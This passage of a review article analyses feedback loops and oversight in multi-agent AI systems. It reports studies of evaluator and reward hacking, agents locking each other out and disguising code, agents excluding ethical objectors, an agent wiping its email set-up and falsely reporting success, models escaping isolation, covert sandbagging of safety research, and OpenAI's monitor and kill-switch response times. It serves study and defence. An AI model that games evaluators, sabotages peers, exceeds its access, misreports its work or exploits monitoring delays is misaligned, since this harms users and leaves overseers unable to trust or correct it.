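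A restart removes what the model learned from a faulty reward model and keeps the comparisons that exposed the fault, but each restart also discards useful training. Blending worked better with a larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match restarting after more rounds.

The experiment shows that repeated correction can bring a small model closer to a fixed standard. The results could be worse with real people, because they disagree with each other and a convincing wrong answer can mislead them. The stand-in used in the experiment had neither problem, and its standard stayed the same. In recursive reward modelling, where earlier agents help people judge, the standard could even shift between rounds.

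### A writer and an evaluator built on the same model

Many multi-agent systems use a second copy of the model as the judge instead of a human. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a loop can move away from its aim without any training. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays, and another scored each version and suggested improvements. After five rounds on each of 23 essays, the evaluator's scores were far higher than those of human raters using the same scoring guide. The human ratings fell in the last round.

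The evaluator's history with the writer seems to have caused much of the inflation. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier versions and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the evaluator's scores and the human scores was clear when writer and evaluator saw the same number of past rounds, and it was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw more of the history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and the human ratings of its later essays rose. For GPT-3.5, the evaluator and the humans agreed on continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation, which are the least subjective to judge.

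This failure takes a stronger form when the evaluator's verdicts are also used to train the writer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to produce the kind of answer it accepted. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before.

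Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects. The judge then overstates accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, so it can be large only if the model is often wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. A model of the same size that could reason began with 84% of its answers right, and its gap after training was only 9 percentage points. An agent working at the limit of its ability is therefore more at risk of a large gap than one doing routine work.

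Adding judges from other companies didn't solve the problem. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a rule that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree let 55% through. The model had never trained against Llama or Gemma, so it had learned to make mistakes that language models in general accept. In another test, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's approval rate barely changed, which is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

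### Breaking the evaluator's dependence on the answer

Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better than adding more judges. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit first, even though the proposed answer was still in view. When this method supplied the rewards, training no longer increased the acceptance of wrong answers.

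A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so *f* can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. This limit gives little protection on work that the judge can't do itself, which is where scalable oversight is most needed.

Even a small amount of external evidence can help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% or even 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

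Feedback loops still need accurate evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each. Because the 3s were closer on average to the reference scores than the earlier ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the empty instructions. In another of Wahi's loops, agents passed 100% of the tests by reading stored answers, although their true pass rate was 68%. In a third, a data-loading error had reversed a correct label, and the loop deleted correct legal rules to match it.

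Wahi's remedy is to let fixed, mechanical checks reject a change even if the judging model approves it, and to plant test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. The report comes from the system's developer and has no comparison group, so it is stronger evidence that the failures occurred than that the remedy works. Wahi also concedes that the agent that rewrites the instructions may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, because it remembers the grader's objections from one attempt to the next. Pan and colleagues' results with shared history suggest this is a real risk.

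### Agents that change their own memory, tools and workflow

In the essay loop, only the essays changed, but some agents also revise themselves as they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects safety when nobody is trying to cause harm. It examined changes to the model, its memory, its tools and the workflow that connects its steps. The first two rows below are for a coding agent that wrote itself notes on strategy during three rounds of software repair. The remaining rows are for a workflow that a program had optimised over 20 rounds for success at coding. The last column is derived from the other columns.

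| Change | Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After | With a remedy | Share of the damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

The remedy for memory was to instruct the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently. Part of the decline may come from filling the prompt with advice about solving coding problems, whatever the advice is. The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts and picked one. The picking step preferred more detailed programs, and a more detailed harmful program usually does more harm. The remedy for the workflow was to tell that step to consider safety.

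An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked an action to good ratings, and then gave it a new request for which that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose past reassurances had been rated well told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average across the models tested, the agents acted against the interests of their users or employer in 72% of cases with the memories and in none without them. Telling the agents to treat memories as a reference lowered this to 51%. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, these figures don't measure how often agents form misleading memories.

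In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to offer refunds to please customers. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, though this result comes from a single run with ten test questions at each check. Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves instead became less safe gradually over 200 steps, even though those tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Testing every ten steps should reveal a gradual decline in time, but a sudden one can do damage between tests, so the agent's memory needs a check whenever the agent adds to it.

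After self-training, a short period of safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the level before self-training.

The results for tools have no baseline, so they don't show whether the agents became less safe. Across eight models, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these unsafe cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning new tools for faults but did not test this, and it would miss about half of the unsafe cases.

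In a test of agents using tools from the internet, researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the projects. When told to assess safety first and refuse anything unsafe, it refused 69.0%. Much of the problem was that the original prompt didn't ask the model to consider safety. Every project in the test was malicious, so the result doesn't show how many safe projects the model would refuse.

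### Teams that leave out the objector

Agents in a team could notice a teammate acting badly and object. The benefit depends on whether any of them objects, whether the others listen, and how much weight one objection has against the rest of the team.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme, compared teams of Claude agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy projects based on US enforcement actions against companies, and two were software projects. Language models graded the consultancy proposals for business value and adherence to the ethical principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

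One client, a bank, wanted to earn more from lending, and its data showed that poorer and minority customers who kept refinancing were the most profitable. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed products that would help customers manage their money. A team of agents proposed selecting customers by low-income postcodes and offering automatic refinancing. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

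In many of the consultancy teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Colleagues with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't respond and then left the objectors out of later messages. Because agents could choose whom to write to, the team's communication network changed to exclude the agents who were trying to correct it. In other cases, the objection led to a small change that didn't fix the problem. The bank proposal gained a plan for documenting compliance, which would help defend the lending scheme against regulators, but the scheme itself stayed.

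The software teams usually lacked the signal. Managers divided the work, and agents weren't told about ethical limits that the managers left out of their subtasks. The reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one run of a news recommendation project, the team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of its top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent and a stated limit of 5%. This looks more like an error than a change of aim, since one agent apparently misread what another's score meant. Checking the finished list against the 5% limit would have exposed the problem.

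Single agents refuse more often than teams, and a refusal gets a high ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the gap between the two on the consultancy tasks. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

The results depend heavily on the model. The table gives the amount by which teams scored below single agents on ethics:

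| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents almost closed on two kinds of task. On the third, both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. A few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages hide. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, and OpenAI's models showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send properly formatted emails. The study shows that a developer can't assume a team is as safe as the model it runs on, but it doesn't establish that teams in general behave worse than single agents.

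Guaranteeing a route from objectors to the agent that writes the final proposal may not be enough to fix this. Across 90 randomly generated consultancy teams, the pattern of links between agents had little effect on ethics, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clear effect. An extra route helped in the tests with damaged messages because the receiving agent used the evidence once it arrived, but an agent that receives an objection can still disregard it.

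### Experts who give way

Teams of agents sometimes listen to the member with the right answer but then average that answer with the others' less accurate ones. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory and Apple, tested teams of four agents on exercises from research on human groups. In one exercise, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79% larger than the expert's. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's, so the problem was not a failure to recognise the expert.

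Transcripts show the other agents proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more often made larger errors relative to the expert, and teams that deferred more made smaller ones. If three agents rank a heater tenth and the expert ranks it second, the average is eighth, which removes only a quarter of the error, a gain of 0.25. In a team of eight, the gain would be 0.125, which fits Pappu and colleagues' finding that larger teams fell further short of their expert.

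The experts also moved towards the others' views, and teams in which they did so more often performed worse on two of the three exercises. In Itkin's network model, correctors hold to the truth whatever their neighbours believe, but a language model told to cooperate may not remain a corrector for long.

Averaging also protects a team from sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the result hardly changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise reduces the influence of both experts and saboteurs, and that training models to be agreeable may have caused this tendency to compromise. They haven't tested whether the training is responsible, which would require comparing models before and after it.

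On standard test questions the picture is less negative than the paper's summary implies. The researchers built teams from different models and ran 100 questions from each of five sets:

| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
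| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The reported losses of 6.3% to 41.1% come from comparing the second column of scores with the last, which assumes that the team always finds whichever member is right. Teams scored clearly below the best single model only on MATH-500. When told which member was best for each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five sets. The researchers used the answer key to choose that member, so a real team wouldn't have this help.

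The survival exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and old. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related test with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while those known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Feedback in these groups can fail before any vote, because agents may not mention facts that only they know.

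Mythos 5 also did best in a test of whether an agent notices that one of its four sources is lying. About 85% of its decisions were right, compared with 62% for the Sonnet models. So an agent can take a lone expert seriously without becoming more gullible, by judging each source on how well its reports fit those of the other sources.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

The agents in these teams shared a task. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours.

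The agents soon found their work undone and assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' processes and disguised their own code as another agent's. This is positive feedback, because each defensive step destroyed more of the others' work and gave them a reason to respond in kind. Each agent could see that its program had disappeared, but not why. Knowing that the others were also following legitimate instructions would have corrected its conduct, but it lacked that information until an agent thought to ask.

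Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents explained their instructions to each other, removed their hostile code and in some cases asked for a human to decide. But Mythos models often locked the others out first and restored their access later, and they could do so faster than weaker models. Counting only final outcomes therefore understates the harm done along the way, which might be serious on a company's live server.

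A truce can also end the conflict without giving users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. One agent, assigned Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests. The agents didn't know why their users wanted different languages, so they could only find out which instruction should take priority by stopping work and asking them.

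## Simulations of long use and records of running systems

Anthropic's conflicting agents ran for four hours, which is long for a controlled experiment, but companies use agents for weeks or months. Evidence about longer use comes from simulations, logs of failed runs, a live trial and companies' accounts of their own monitoring.

### A simulation of drift

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 workflows in which teams of agents automated office tasks, analysed investments or checked transactions for compliance. The simulated histories ran from 5 to 1,847 interactions and stood for 3 to 18 months of use. Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index, which compares a team's recent behaviour with its first 20 interactions. The index is a weighted average of 12 measures, each from 0 to 1, in four groups:

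- consistency of answers, reasoning and confidence (30% of the index)
- choice, order and settings of tools (25%)
- coordination, including how often agents agree and how many messages a handover takes (25%)
- length of outputs, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in (20%)

Each reading covers 50 interactions, and under Rath's rule, three readings in a row below 0.75 count as drift. Because the index is an average, it can hide a serious fault. If the last group fell to zero while the others stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80, which would not count as drift even if people had to override every decision.

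In the simulation, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure uses a looser threshold of 0.85. At the early rate of decline, a team that started at 0.94 would take about 120 interactions to reach 0.75. The decline sped up from 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 to 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath suggests this happened because of positive feedback, in which agents' outputs return to them through shared memory and conversation history, so one needlessly long answer encourages more of them.

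Teams with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks and needed human help about three times as often as teams above 0.85, which completed 87.3%. The comparison of human help is partly circular, because the index includes human help as one of its 12 measures.

It is hard to tell how common drift was even within the simulation, because the paper does not reconcile its figures. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53.2% of the investment workflows, 39.7% of the compliance workflows and 31.8% of the office workflows. These rates imply about 343 cases among all 847 workflows, and Rath counts 342. But a workflow counted as drifting only if it stayed below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions, and half the workflows lasted 127 interactions or fewer. Nearly all the cases would then have to come from the longer half, about four in five of which would have drifted.

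Rath also simulated three remedies, with 50 workflows for each and 50 without any:

| Remedy | What it does | Index at the start | Index after 200 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Memory consolidation | Summarises the last 100 interactions every 50 turns and drops the rest | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Drift-aware routing | Sends work to stable agents and restarts drifting ones from their original instructions | 0.94 | 0.84 |
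| Behavioural anchoring | Adds examples of early behaviour to the prompt, and more of them as drift increases | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| All three | | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Using all three remedies together required 23% more computation and increased the typical completion time by 9%. Anchoring was the most effective single remedy, but it assumes that the team behaved well at the start. In the billing example, the planner made its mistake at step 1, so anchoring would keep showing the agents examples based on the wrong currency unit. The index relies on the same assumption, so it can't detect a fault present from the beginning, and it counts a justified change of method as drift.

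Rath studied simulated histories with synthetic labels and measured no deployed system. The limitations section mentions 18-month observation windows and data from financial services, but the methods section describes only the simulations. The paper also doesn't give the rules that made the simulated agents drift, so readers can't tell whether the acceleration is a finding or an assumption. The simulation is more useful for choosing what to monitor than for predicting when a real team of agents will go wrong.

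### What logs of failed runs can show

Cemri and colleagues instead based their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, on real runs. They studied over 200 logs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that they used a language model to label logs on a larger scale, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection contains 1,642 logs.

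| Group | Types of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, lacking a condition for stopping | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, wandering off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% |
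| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking wrongly | 21.3% |

"Misalignment" here means poor coordination and doesn't imply that any agent has the wrong aim. Each share is one group's percentage of all failures, so the shares add up to 100% whether a team fails on 5% of its tasks or 80%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* links the shares to the smaller set of logs, and they may differ in the larger one.

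Missing and faulty checks account for somewhat less than 21.3% of failures, since the verification group also includes stopping too early. This figure doesn't measure how many failures better checking would prevent. If the checker in the billing example had approved the program, the log might carry the label "checking wrongly", even though the fault began in the plan. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that some types of failure span several stages of a run and affect later exchanges. On the other hand, a good check of the finished product could catch many failures that MAST assigns to design or coordination. To measure the effect of a check, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without it, as in the experiments with planted errors.

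The types also reflect the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at teams whose members keep their own private context and work for different people. Some MAST types, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur in these teams. The teams also fail in ways that MAST doesn't include, such as never discovering that another agent has the skill a task needs. Even among similar systems, the proportions change. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs, repeated steps were one of the most common types, at 15.7%, and wrong checks made up 9.1%.

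The logs are also old for this field, so they are a poor guide to how often current teams fail. Cemri and colleagues argued in 2025, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models alone would not remove all these failures. Zhou and colleagues found that layout mattered more than the model, which supports that argument. But the upgrade that made Anthropic's separate evaluator unnecessary on some tasks suggests that at least some of the shares have changed.

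Lists of incidents from live use are also biased, because they leave out wrong answers that nobody noticed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from live use, which covers failures that show up on a bill, such as runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets.

### Two weeks with live agents

A live trial can reveal failures that no log has recorded yet. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock on their own virtual machines, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them and found at least ten significant security breaches.

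In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it raised the option of resetting the whole email account. The researcher approved this and confirmed it when Ash asked. Ash then wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the message still on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the software by hand.

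This exchange included a human approval step, but the approval came from the person who wanted the deletion and had no authority over the agent. The agent also wrongly reported success, and only a check of the mailbox itself revealed the error. Shapira and colleagues saw the same kind of false report in several other cases.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, but then supplied the full email that contained the number, along with bank and medical details. It had earlier listed six emails, and when the person told it to check whether it had left any out, it returned 18. The self-check made the leak worse because Jarvis checked for completeness, as asked, when it should have checked whether the person had a right to the emails.

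Shapira and colleagues also tried to draw agents into endless loops, for instance by having them relay each other's messages. The failures they observed included uncontrolled use of resources and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. Some attacks did not work, including an attempt to obtain agents' configuration files.

The participants were looking for weaknesses, and one success was enough to prove that a weakness existed. The trial was not designed to measure how often agents fail. It also provides little evidence about loops that run without people, because the researchers did much of the correcting. The software was supposed to prompt each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention, but scheduled tasks often failed to start, and usually a person noticed and restarted the job.

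### Detecting, deciding and stopping

AI companies run correction loops on a much larger scale, and OpenAI has published some of its response times. A response has three stages: a monitor detects a problem, a person or program decides to intervene, and the system stops the agent. A fast stage is of little use if another is slow.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the internet and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active on such tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes what the company changed. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. This monitoring uses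 roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of misconduct.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end, which was too late to stop anything in the session. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a reviewing model now checks the most advanced training runs and the company's internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

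For the last stage, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing output for it. Once someone stops the job, further requests fail, so the halt doesn't depend on the agent or the job's code responding to a stop command. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* attributes the 35-second delay to temporarily stored permissions, which the system needs to handle the volume of requests.

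The table illustrates what these times mean for an agent that takes one action every ten seconds, if every stage takes the longest time its target allows.

| Stage | Time | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Alerting staff | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Deciding whether to pause | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Stopping output | 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |

The agent would take more than 540 actions before it stopped, and a team of 100 such agents would take more than 54,000. OpenAI is working towards reducing the 35 seconds to zero, but that would barely change the total.

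An incident at OpenAI in September, before the company introduced Control Room, shows that detecting a problem can be much faster than stopping it. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. Control Room fixes the mechanism for stopping a run, but staff still need a clear rule for when to use it.

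Halting an agent can't overshoot the way delayed corrections do in the mathematical models, but it also repairs nothing. Someone still has to undo what the agent did and find out why. Part of that work happens in training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during training and uses the results to help decide whether to continue a run or change it. The company calls its tests proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

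### What the company figures leave out

Response times don't measure how much misconduct the monitors miss or how much harmless work they interrupt. These correspond to the correction and corruption rates of a checking step. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number of halts caused by false alerts.

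False alerts matter because serious misconduct is presumably rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 sessions involve it, and a monitor catches nine of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 109 alerts, of which about 100 would be false. Ruling out the false ones at 30 minutes each would take about 50 hours, and staff who see so many false alerts may become slower to pause a run.

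OpenAI has data that could help fill the gap. Its first layer of detectors screens some of the traffic, and the company sends a random 5% of what they clear to a reviewing model. If that model finds a problem in one of every 1,000 cases it reviews, the detectors probably miss a problem in about one of every 1,000 cases they clear. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewing model can miss problems too.

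OpenAI's published detection figures come mostly from replays of past incidents. When it replayed the July activity with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, over 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, knowing what had happened, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor. In a replay of other cases, OpenAI found that new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity, but this doesn't show how many actions were caught or missed.

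Monitors also depend on agents leaving visible signs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed a model covertly doing poor work on safety research.

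Reading a model's internal activity may eventually help with this problem. Anthropic already runs monitors that do this, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. OpenAI likewise combines monitoring with isolation, training and other controls, so that one can limit the harm when another fails.

### Where people approve the work

A monitor that acts after the fact always leaves some actions uncorrected. An approval checkpoint avoids this by making the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, places such checkpoints in the harness, where they limit how far an agent can decide and act on its own.

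Checkpoints make agents wait for approval, and the wait grows with the number of agents. Nobody can carefully approve an action every ten seconds, and Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. So checkpoints are most practical for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as wiping an email account or deleting a customer's records. The approval request also has to reach someone with authority over the agent, which didn't happen in Ash's case.

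Who can set a checkpoint depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs every agent and can apply controls to the whole system.
- Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none of them can control all the agents alone.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists.

The billing team is in the first situation, because the shop can pause all four agents at once. If the payment provider ran its own agent, the shop could still hold back its next message to that agent, but the agent might already have charged customers based on the last one.
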